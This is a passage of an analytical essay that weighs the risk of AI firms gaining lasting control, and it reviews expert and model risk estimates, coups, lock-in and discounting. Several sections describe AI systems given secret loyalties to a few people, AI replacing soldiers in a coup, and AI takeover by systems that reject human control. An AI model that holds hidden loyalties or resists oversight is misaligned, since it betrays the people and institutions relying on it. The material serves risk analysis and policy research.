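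Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup more likely. Institutions might replace staff with AI systems that obey only the person at the top. AI systems might have hidden loyalties to a few people while appearing to serve the institutions that use them. And a few people might have exclusive access to systems that surpass human experts in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state and military officials as well as company leaders, and think a coup is possible even if several firms have similar models.

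This threat model is more straightforward for a government than for a firm, because a head of state already commands an army, whereas a company would first need the state to depend on its systems, or would need an overwhelming technical lead. 80,000 Hours accepts that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but points out that small forces have overthrown weaker governments, as 150 soldiers did in Gabon in the 1960s, because other troops did not intervene. Armed forces will presumably test AI systems before relying on them and could buy from several suppliers, but competition with a foreign power might rush them. Even a successful coup would give its leaders control of only one country, which is far from control over everyone.

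### Wealth large enough to bypass institutions

Firms could gain control by economic means without anyone breaking the law. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI became better than people at most tasks, a similar sum might go to the companies that supply it. 80,000 Hours argues that this could also change governments' incentives. A state that depends on taxes from its workers has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI companies paid most of the taxes instead, officials would have more reason to please those companies than to please voters.

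Vincent and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at information markets. Because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero, and the people who produce it struggle to earn a return. AI makes it easier to extract value from other people's information, so the gains go to whoever has the capital to do this on a large scale. They call the extreme case, in which wealth and market power end up with one or very few actors, a "capital singularity". They don't estimate how strong this pressure is. Cheap copying also hurts AI developers, who, as the paper notes, train their models on the output of competitors' models.

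At its most extreme, the economic route would let one company or country outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose that its output is a share s of the world total, that it grows at a rate g each year, and that everyone else grows at a rate w. The ratio of its output to everyone else's after t years is

R(t) = s / (1 − s) × [(1 + g) / (1 + w)]ᵗ.

To own 99% of world output, an actor needs 99 times the output of the rest of the world combined. If its output grows 30% a year while the rest of the world's grows 10% (both figures are illustrative), an actor that starts with half of world output reaches 99% in about 27 years. One that starts with 1% takes about 55 years. If the rest of the world copies enough of the technology to grow at 20%, those times roughly double, to about 57 and 115 years.

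80,000 Hours lists conditions that make this harder than the formula suggests. The actor must start with more than half of world output, and no country now has more than a quarter. It must be willing to give up some of the gains from trade, presumably because trade spreads its technology and enriches others. It must keep its own people from passing on the technology. It must also accept the precedent it sets, because a faction that gained more than half of the winning group's resources could then outgrow the rest of the group in the same way. Firms are far from meeting the first condition. Even after very fast growth, Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion in May 2026, about 0.04% of world output.

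Outgrowing a single state would be easier. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company with a monopoly on advanced AI that reinvests a larger share of its income than the rest of the country does, until it owns most of what the country produces and effectively becomes the government. They present this as possible but don't say how plausible it is.

Price competition would stop most firms long before that point. If several companies sell models of similar quality, customers can switch to a cheaper one, and much of the $50 trillion would reach users as cheaper goods and services, whereas a monopolist could keep it. Prices may also stay high without a monopoly if chips are scarce, but much of the money would then go to the chip makers and cloud companies rather than to the developers. Epoch reports that the hourly cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

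States can do more than tax these companies. In April 2025 the US government tightened its export controls and blocked AMD from selling its MI308 chip to China. AMD had to comply even though it had billions of dollars at stake, and it took an $800 million charge that quarter (You et al.). Buyers in China have still obtained large numbers of restricted chips by smuggling, but a data centre is much harder to hide than a crate of chips. Governments can inspect one, cut off its power or take it over. The danger relevant to premise 2 is that governments might become unwilling to use these powers, because they depend on the company's systems or revenue, or because they no longer understand what the company is doing.

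### Control over what people know

Epistemic interference would worsen that last weakness. Companies and officials may hide what their systems can do. Progress may be too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People may come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour their makers, by design or because nobody checked. A company could also lobby every legislator with individually tailored arguments and offers. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of its three routes and doubts that it could produce extreme concentration alone. Human defences against persuasion may be fairly good already. Having several independent AI providers would also make bias easier to detect, because users could compare their answers.

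To illustrate how the routes might combine, 80,000 Hours invents a company called Apex AI. Apex automates AI research in 2029, and its rivals do the same within months. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a council and gives Apex three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. When the president tries to block a merger between Apex and its main competitor, economic models that run on Apex's technology predict a collapse, and the attempt fails. By 2035 the executives of the two companies effectively steer the council, without a coup. The story is coherent, but it depends on three government decisions that could each go differently: to centralise development, to give the companies a share in running it, and to rely on their systems for advice about their own merger.

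### One firm or several

Frequent changes of leader are good evidence against control by one firm, but much weaker evidence against control by several, because first place could pass among the same three companies every seven weeks for decades. As of April 2025, according to Davidson and colleagues, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the table on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Open-weight models are better evidence against joint control, because they let people outside the group use almost the same technology.

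Even so, several firms are less dangerous than one. Davidson and colleagues argue that if one company is far ahead, no outsider has the expertise to audit its systems, and the government and armed forces have nobody else to buy from. Rivals can expose each other's misconduct and hire each other's dissatisfied staff. They check each other less well where they share an interest, such as opposing a tax on AI profits or a law that would open their internal models to inspection.

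The chance of concentrated control is therefore a sum of two parts:

P(control, given the advance) = P(one firm far ahead) × P(checks fail, given one) + P(no firm far ahead) × P(checks fail, given several).

The example's 20% could come from a 25% chance that one firm pulls far ahead, a 50% chance that outside checks fail if it does, and a 10% chance that they fail if no firm does. These figures are also illustrative. Cases with a runaway leader contribute 12.5 percentage points and the other cases contribute 7.5. If turnover among the leading firms persuades someone to halve the chance of a runaway leader, the total falls only to 15%, because the checks still have a 10% chance of failing when no firm pulls far ahead. Halving both chances that the checks fail would instead lower the total to 10%. With the worked example's other figures unchanged, the safeguard stops being worthwhile when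 the total falls below about 9%.

The probability of premise 2 should go up if one company holds first place for a year or more while AI does most of its research, if open-weight models fall further behind, or if OpenAI and Anthropic approach the 80% share of computing power in Epoch's projection. It should also go up if governments come to rely on a single supplier or companies stop releasing their best models. It should go down if new companies reach the frontier, if laws let regulators inspect internal models, or if armed forces buy from competing suppliers. A sudden advance gives the leader a larger advantage and leaves legislators less time to respond, so someone who expects the change to take decades should use a lower figure than someone who expects AI to take over its own development within a few months.

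## Published estimates of the risk and how far to trust them

The worked example gives a 0.3% chance that a few firms will gain control of transformative AI within 15 years and abuse it for a long time. Published estimates of what look like similar risks run from about 0.01% to 18%. Much of that spread arises because the estimates cover different events and periods.

### The survey of 272 experts

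*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

The researchers presented 24 risks, from discrimination to environmental harm. For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this once for a business-as-usual scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which governments and organisations make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

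The average estimated chance of catastrophic harm from what the researchers call power centralization was 18.0% under business as usual and 11% with pragmatic mitigations. The risk ranked fourth in average severity. Asked to name the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% of participants included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

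The question behind the 18% was much broader than whether a few companies will seize lasting power. It was titled "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" and covered any group that gains power and resources through AI, including governments. An expert who expected only that AI would make its owners much richer, and everyone else relatively poorer, could reasonably have given a high figure.

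The threshold for catastrophe was also low in some respects. Harm reached the top level if it involved more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or "authoritarian lock-in", among other things. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so $100 billion is about 0.1% of it. If lost output is a rough guide to lost welfare, that is 0.001 world-years, and the harm in the worked example is 30,000 times as large. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of harm at the same level may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The threshold was high in another respect, because the scale put the breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover one level lower, at "severe". The 18% may therefore leave out the capture of a single country, which premise 3 could include.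 The published average does not break the 18% down by kind of outcome.

Participants rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so just 80 of the 272 rated power centralization. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. The 95% interval around the 18% runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, but it accounts only for how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, not for any bias they all share.

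The format may also have raised the figure. A participant who had no idea what would happen and put 20 points on each of the five levels would have reported a 20% chance of catastrophe. On average, participants gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more. The researchers warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated, but it still suggests that many participants took "catastrophe" to mean something fairly mild or gave it too many points.

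The difference between the two scenarios may be more informative than either estimate alone, since some of these problems affect both. Pragmatic mitigations cut the estimated risk from power centralization by about two-fifths, and the risk from competitive dynamics, meaning developers rushing out unsafe systems, by nearly three-fifths, from 16.6% to 7%. The experts apparently think concentrated power is harder to prevent. One wrote that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the problem self-reinforcing. A safeguard that removed two-fifths of the risk would still be worth its cost in the worked example. However, the researchers did not say which measures the mitigations included or what they would cost, so participants may have imagined different policies.

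### The forecasting tournament

For comparison, Saeri and colleagues cite forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuasive ones. Rose Hadshar and the institute report the median forecasts below, where a catastrophe means AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

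| Group | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 3% |

Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and these to the stricter threshold of about 800 million deaths instead of one million. That must be part of the explanation, but the choice of forecasters also matters. The AI experts' figure for 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters', though both groups answered the same question at the same time. The forecasts are also old, since they closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

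The threshold makes the tournament a poor guide to the danger from firms. A misaligned AI that killed a billion people would count as a catastrophe, but a company that disempowered everyone without killing anybody would not. The chance of extreme power concentration could therefore be higher than the tournament's low figures.

These estimates do help to show at which premise sceptics stop agreeing. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. So the typical superforecaster thought extinction very unlikely even if the technology arrived. Someone could accept premise 1 completely and be just as sceptical about lasting abuse by firms.

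Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for many decades, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will forecast. The people who did best at this tended to give lower risks. Among AI experts, the top fifth (only five people) put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, against 12% for the whole group. This may mean that better forecasters worry less, but superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar and the institute note that superforecasters are a small community who often discuss their forecasts.

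### Tom Davidson's estimate for coups

Tom Davidson, lead author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, has estimated the probability of an AI-enabled coup, which is closer to the event in the argument. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* rebroadcasts a Future of Life Institute interview with him. The host's introduction gives his estimate as roughly a 10% chance of such a coup in the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% without AI. In the interview, Davidson said "10% or something" and explained that he was thinking about the United States, which the introduction doesn't mention. He would not give a figure for the next five years, but he said a coup that soon could not be ruled out if AI quickly took over AI research.

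He also gave 10% for the United States in another podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, but specified no time period and called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a few companies will probably build superintelligent systems, and that their leaders will face few effective checks and will want somewhat more power. He was less sure that any of them would do something egregious, such as giving the systems a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He suggested treating the uncertain part as two steps with a 40% chance each, which gives 16%, a figure he described as roughly in the range of 10%. He then wondered whether the estimate should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the government. His reasoning would support 5% or 25% nearly as well.

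Davidson did not say how much of the 10% comes from companies. Companies would have the best models by default, but he thinks they face a harder technical problem than a president, who could openly demand that military AI obey the commander in chief. A company would have to hide its systems' loyalty to it from every test, including tests that outsiders might invent five years later. It would also have to build that loyalty into hundreds of specialised military systems while contractors looked for flaws.

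The estimate is too broad for this argument because it includes coups by heads of state and coups that might not last. It is also too narrow because it covers only one country and leaves out firms that become too rich to control without staging a coup.

### When language models agree

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to a question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The question asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the median was 5% and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. A few researchers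 answered 100%.

The close agreement among models from 33 developers is little evidence that the true figure is near 10%, because their training data overlap heavily and probably include published surveys on this question. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by how developers trained the models to behave.

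A standard formula shows how much difference this makes. If the errors of n estimates have a correlation of ρ between every pair, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, which is an illustrative figure, the result is about 2. Collecting more models would hardly help, because an average cannot remove an error that they all share. The models would also probably have said something close to 10% whether the real risk was 1% or 30%, so a person who learns their answer has little reason to change their mind.

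Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as repetition. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates of the risk, rising from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave roughly the same best guess but a higher upper end to their range. These differences may reflect a better understanding of AI, or only greater absorption of the literature. Researchers could test this by training models without the published estimates and repeating the question.

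The models' estimates are mostly about loss of control over AI, which 88% of their answers gave as the most likely cause. Almost none gave malicious use by people, the closest option to a deliberate power grab by a firm.

### The case against using these numbers

A more basic objection applies to nearly all of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates because forecasters cannot justify them to someone who disagrees.

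One way to justify a probability is to count how often similar things have happened. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI causing human extinction has no useful reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

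Another way is to derive the probability from a theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but they know how the frequency of impacts falls as asteroids get larger, so they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of catastrophic ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record, which forecasters might cite when they have neither a reference class nor a theory, cannot show whether they exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the correct probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true risk is one in a million. They calculate that reliably identifying the better forecaster would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion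 with the Brier score, another common measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophes are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting as research or as a guide for private decisions, but they think a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a guess does not provide one.

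### Base rates and questions that can be scored

Most of this is convincing about human extinction, but power grabs by people are much more familiar. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that there were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, or about four a year. Most were outside mature democracies.

Even a record of no coups can give a rough probability. Suppose 25 mature democracies went through those 50 years without a successful military coup, which makes 1,250 country-years with no events. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, adds one to the number of events and two to the number of trials. This gives 1/1,252, or about 0.08% a year, and 2.4% over 30 years. That is close to Davidson's 2% for the United States without AI, although his figure also covers elected leaders who gradually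 remove the checks on their own power, as in Venezuela and Hungary. If only ten countries counted as mature democracies, the 30-year figure would be 5.8%. The choice of reference class matters, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but here it changes the answer by only a factor of two or three.

However, the record includes no coups carried out with advanced AI, and AI might change how coups work. In his AXRP interview, Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe that the other soldiers have already accepted it. If AI systems replaced the soldiers, a plotter would have nobody to persuade. Davidson thinks that secret loyalty from 10% of the systems might be enough if the rest did nothing in a crisis. History can therefore support only the 2% in his estimate, and the other eight points depend on his judgement about AI.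 We also can't infer from military coups how often a company would attempt one. The record does give reason for caution about assuming that a coup would be permanent, since some do not last. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back.

The example of coups also weakens the claim that nobody can measure skill at forecasting rare events. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, two forecasters answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two would forecast differently on only about one question in a hundred. Suppose instead that both forecast the same 1,000 independent events, each with a true probability of 0.1%. The forecaster who says 1% expects about ten of the events to happen, while the accurate one expects one, so the results would usually show who was right. With roughly 190 countries,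 yearly forecasts of coups would produce 1,000 questions in a little over five years, though coups in neighbouring countries may not be fully independent and many countries have a higher risk than 0.1%.

People can also forecast the conditions that would make a power grab easier, and check those forecasts within a year or two. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast, Davidson lists several such conditions, including the revenue of AI companies, how much of the government and armed forces AI has automated, and how much outsiders know about the use of dangerous capabilities. A forecaster who predicted these well would deserve more trust about premise 2, but less of that trust would carry over to premise 3, because being good at predicting a company's revenue doesn't make someone good at predicting whether its chief executive would abuse absolute power.

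Another reply is that unreliable forecasts undermine confidence on both sides. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil (the site's earlier name), accepted that the forecasts are unreliable but asked how anyone could then be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make the risk worse. A decision not to act also depends on a probability, even if nobody states it. In the worked example, the safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of harm is above about 0.13%. A government that accepts the example's other figures but rejects the safeguard is acting as if the chance were lower than that, and it has no better way to show this than the forecasters do. Englander's reply does not establish that governments should act, though. Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that those who want to restrict people's freedom should have to make their case first. That seems reasonable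 for a ban on open models, but less so for a rule requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do.

### Which estimates come closest

The table ranks the estimates by how closely they match the event in the argument.

| Rank | Estimate | Event and period | Main differences from the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Davidson: about 10% | AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years | Includes heads of state; one country; no minimum duration |
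| 2 | Saeri and colleagues: 18%, or 11% with mitigations | Catastrophic harm from power centralization by 2030 | Includes governments and unequal benefits; a $100 billion loss is enough |
| 3 | AI researchers: median 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no time limit | Includes every cause, especially misaligned AI |
| 4 | Language models: median 10% | Same question as the researchers | Same differences, and probably copied in part from human estimates |
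| 5 | Tournament: 0.01% to 0.35% | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity by 2030 | Excludes any seizure of power that kills fewer people |

The closest match is also the least careful estimate, because Davidson made it up in conversation, while the tournament participants spent months on theirs. It would also be wrong to average the two highest-ranked figures, because they are estimates of different quantities.

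Davidson's figure still helps show how sceptical someone must be to reject the safeguard. If the yearly chance is constant, a 10% chance of a coup in the United States over 30 years is about 5% over 15. The safeguard then breaks even if about one in 38 of those coups would be carried out by a firm and cause as much harm as in the worked example. If Davidson's figure is ten times too high, the break-even proportion is about one in four. The true proportion could plausibly be above or below either of these. The United States has only about 4% of the world's people, so a coup there could reduce the world's welfare by 30% for a century only if its effects spread far beyond the country's borders and outlasted the people who carried it out.

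## How to measure the harm

In the worked example, abusive firms reduce the world's welfare by 30% for 100 years. Harm is the difference between two futures, so this figure means little without a description of what would have happened otherwise. There are at least three alternatives to control by a few firms. Many firms, governments and users might share control of AI, a state might control it, or transformative AI might never arrive.

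### The comparison future

Whether control of AI by a few firms counts as a loss or a gain can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose, for illustration, that welfare would stay at today's level without the advance and rise by 50% if control of AI were dispersed. If a few firms took control and kept nearly all the benefits, total welfare might rise by only 5%, because extra money does little for people who are already very rich. Welfare would then be 30% lower than under dispersed control, but 5% higher than without the advance.

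Concentrated control should be compared with the future that a precaution would bring about. If the precaution is to stop AI development, that future is one without the advance. A precaution against firms would usually let the advance go ahead, and the resulting future would probably be a mixture. 80,000 Hours points out that more government oversight of AI companies might make a power grab by a company harder but one by officials easier. If a quarter of the harm that the safeguard prevents were replaced by equally bad abuse by a state, the safeguard would save about 0.034 world-years instead of 0.045, and its net gain would fall from nine days to five.

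A democratic government isn't automatically a safe alternative. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems across political regimes, found that design and deployment choices such as pooling huge amounts of data and leaving gaps in oversight can strengthen coercion and erode accountability under any regime. The systems did not need to be especially advanced or accurate to have these effects.

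Dispersed control might also go badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any takeover, as AI gradually replaces human labour and thinking, weakening voting and consumer choice. If people would lose some influence even under dispersed control, the harm attributed to the firms should include only the additional loss.

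Power is already unevenly spread. 80,000 Hours notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and over 800 million live on less than $3 a day. Most of the world's people therefore have no real vote to lose, although their rulers still need their labour.

### Kinds of loss

The loss from monopoly pricing is the easiest to estimate. When a firm raises its price, the extra money moves from customers to shareholders, so the world as a whole loses only the benefit of the purchases that people give up. Suppose AI services account for 10% of world output, monopolists charge 50% more than the competitive price, and people buy 20% less as a result. With a straight-line demand curve, the lost benefit is ½ × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5% of the original spending, which is 0.5% of world output. If output is a rough guide to welfare, the world loses 0.005 world-years each year.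 The example assumes a loss of 0.3, which is 60 times as large, so high prices alone cannot justify that figure.

The harm of an atrocity can also be measured, at least in years of life lost. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and 80,000 Hours cites this as an example of what a small group can do with unchecked power. If a regime killed a quarter of the world's people, and each had 40 years left to live, the loss would be 10 world-years. The loss in the worked example is three times as large, so by this measure a century of moderately worse lives is a greater harm than the murder of two billion people. Anyone who rejects that ranking thinks harm includes more than lost welfare, and should give killing some extra weight.

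The harm of political disempowerment depends on whether political equality matters in itself. If votes matter only because they produce better government, people with a kind and competent ruler lose little except their protection against a worse one. But they lose something every year if equality matters in itself. Suppose this loss is worth 5% of welfare. In the example, the chance of concentrated control is 1%, and 70% of those cases involve no lasting abuse. If control in those cases also lasted a century, each would lose 5 world-years, adding 0.01 × 0.7 × 5 = 0.035 world-years to the expected loss of 0.09. Surveys can measure what people would pay to keep their vote, but not whether equality has a value beyond what people want.

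A permanently worse future is the hardest harm to measure. A small group might impose its current beliefs without ever questioning them. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Rulers who cared about being right might encourage more moral reflection than would otherwise occur, but they would draw on a narrow range of experience. To measure the loss, we would need to know what a freer civilisation would have achieved, and for how long.

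### Duration and discounting

If a regime has the same probability h of falling every year, it lasts 1/h years on average. If h is 1%, the average is 100 years, though half of such regimes would fall within 69. A yearly loss of 0.3 world-years then adds up to 30 world-years on average, as in the worked example. If h is 0.1%, the average total is 300 world-years.

Discounting means giving less weight to harm the further it lies in the future. With a discount rate of d a year, the total is approximately

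L = 0.3 / (h + d).

The two rates add together because, with each year, the regime is less likely to have survived and any harm it does counts for less. The table compares no discounting with a discount rate of 1%.

| Yearly chance that the regime falls | Average duration | Loss without discounting (world-years) | Loss discounted at 1% a year (world-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 3 | 2.7 |
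| 1% | 100 years | 30 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 300 | 27 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 300,000 | 30 |

These choices can affect the expected loss more than all the probabilities in the argument combined, so two people who agree on every forecast can still reach very different estimates of the harm. Making the advance, concentrated control and lasting abuse all certain would multiply the example's expected loss by about 333. Extending the average duration from a century to a million years would multiply the loss by 10,000 without discounting, but only double it with discounting.

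Discounting can also change whether the safeguard is worth having. At an h of 1%, discounting reduces the safeguard's benefit to 0.0225 world-years, barely more than the 0.02 lost by adopting it. If the abuse would not begin for 15 years, discounting for the delay lowers the benefit to about 0.019, which is less than the loss.

Economists discount money partly because future people will probably be richer and gain less from each extra pound. This reason does not apply to world-years, which already measure welfare. The philosopher David Thorstad discusses two other reasons for discounting in *High risk, low reward* (2023). One is uncertainty about whether future benefits will materialise. But h already covers the chance that the regime falls, so the discount rate should not include it again. The other is pure time preference, the view that welfare matters less simply because it comes later,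 which many philosophers find hard to justify. At 1% a year, a person's welfare a century from now counts for 37% as much as the same welfare today, and in a thousand years for about 0.004%. A small discount rate for the chance that an unrelated disaster ends civilisation is easier to defend.

### Whether a regime could last for millions of years

The most detailed case for very long duration is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers used such AI to set up an institution, and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its original goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

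Such an institution would have to preserve its goals, keep its staff loyal and prevent anyone from overthrowing it. It could store its goals in digital minds that know how its founders would have judged hard cases, and protect those minds with error correction and copies worldwide. AI staff might change their values as they learned, but the institution could regularly reset them to a tested state, or put a question to many copies and follow the majority. If a new idea kept unsettling them, it could ban the idea, or even halt philosophy and technological progress. It could also watch everyone else for signs of a rival, which would take few resources.

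Finnveden and colleagues think the fall of past regimes is poor evidence that an AI-backed regime would fall too, because AI could remove what brought them down. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Like Stead and Hobbs, they expect loyal AI to free rulers from depending on mortal successors and human soldiers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes similar mechanisms, including AI surveillance that identifies dissenters.

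However, Finnveden and colleagues discuss what is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution that cannot be changed later, and they cannot rule out every source of drift in an AI system's values. Their argument also requires the regime to dominate the world already, whereas a company that had captured one country would still have foreign rivals.

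The causes of collapse also add up. If foreign intervention, succession, changing values and rebellion each have a 1% chance per year of ending a regime, it lasts about 25 years on average. Removing any three raises the average to only 100 years. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. To last a million years, a regime would have to eliminate nearly every cause of collapse.

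Rulers could do this gradually, though, starting with enough stability for a few decades and using that time to build more. Suppose the yearly chance of collapse starts at 5% and halves every 20 years. The regime then has about a 24% chance of never falling, whereas at a constant 5% it would last 20 years on average. The first few decades would therefore matter most, both for the rulers and for anyone hoping to remove them.

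*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Its reasons are that AI spreads across borders, police cannot threaten an autonomous AI agent into obedience, and automation leaves the state with many redundant and disaffected citizens. But redundant citizens may have little power to act on their anger. And if nobody can control the AI, Finnveden and colleagues point out that a likely result is rule by misaligned AI, which would end the human regime without giving people their power back.

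Even sympathetic writers admit that this part of the argument is weak. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest points of a series of essays on how AI could shape the far future, and calls the series' main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". A century seems a reasonable central estimate of how long an entrenched regime would last. But a 1% chance that it would last a million years adds 10,000 years to its average duration, so without discounting, the total harm depends almost entirely on that 1%.

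### Human rulers and AI rulers

How bad each year would be depends on who is in charge. In his AXRP interview, Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups second in importance to AI takeover, partly because he can easily imagine the people who seized control keeping it for a very long time. But in a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

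He first compares the average AI with the average person, which is the wrong comparison because only some of either would seize power. Evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, while developers can train AI systems to be kind and can monitor them far more closely than anyone monitors a person. He considers the models of early 2025 nicer, more patient and more honest than most people.

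Here AI's greater unpredictability counts against it. Suppose we score the values of humans and AIs on an arbitrary scale, and humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. If only those scoring below −1 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.1, even though AIs have better values on average.

Davidson thinks this overstates the danger from AI. Whether an AI seizes power depends largely on whether it accepts human control, and training could fail to make it accept control while still giving it fairly good values. People willing to take over a country are unusually likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. A human ruler might also be sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely for an AI. A human might make disastrous mistakes that a much more capable AI would avoid, although a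 human who took AI advice could avoid them too.

His optimism depends heavily on how developers train future systems. He notes that much of the training may come from automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness, and the resulting AI might use the future for things of almost no value to people. The selection effect is also weaker for some firms than for coup plotters, because an executive whose company gradually becomes indispensable need not be as ruthless as someone who orders an armed takeover. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong recalled that he and several others had previously considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better. With so little agreement, a policy that greatly raises one risk to lower the other would be unwise.

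### Reasons for a milder outcome

80,000 Hours gives three reasons why life under a few rulers might be tolerable. AI could create so much wealth that even a small share would leave ordinary people better off than today's richest. Rulers who were certain of keeping power would have less reason to censor people or torture dissidents. And the rulers might want to improve the world, perhaps having taken power reluctantly to stop a dangerous race. 80,000 Hours does not find these reasons especially compelling. Rulers could still be cruel out of spite or fanaticism, and those who began with good intentions would face no consequences for abandoning them.

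Material abundance does the least to reduce the measured harm, because dispersed control would probably create abundance too. The point about repression matters more, because it suggests that the longest-lasting regimes may be the mildest. Suppose half of abusive regimes are insecure and harsh, reducing welfare by 50% for 20 years, and the other half are secure and mild, reducing it by 10% for 180 years. The average loss is 30% and the average duration is 100 years, as in the worked example. Multiplying these averages gives 30 world-years, but the actual losses are 10 and 18 world-years, an average of 14. If secure rulers were instead the cruel ones, with losses of 10% for 20 years and 50% for 180, the average would be 46. Anyone who estimates severity and duration separately therefore also needs a view on how they are related.

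### Thorstad's model

Writers who expect lock-in often conclude that the stakes are astronomical. Thorstad challenges this conclusion for existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's potential. In his simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, every catastrophe is an extinction, each century of human life has the same value v, and each century carries the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then

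V = v(1 − r) / r.

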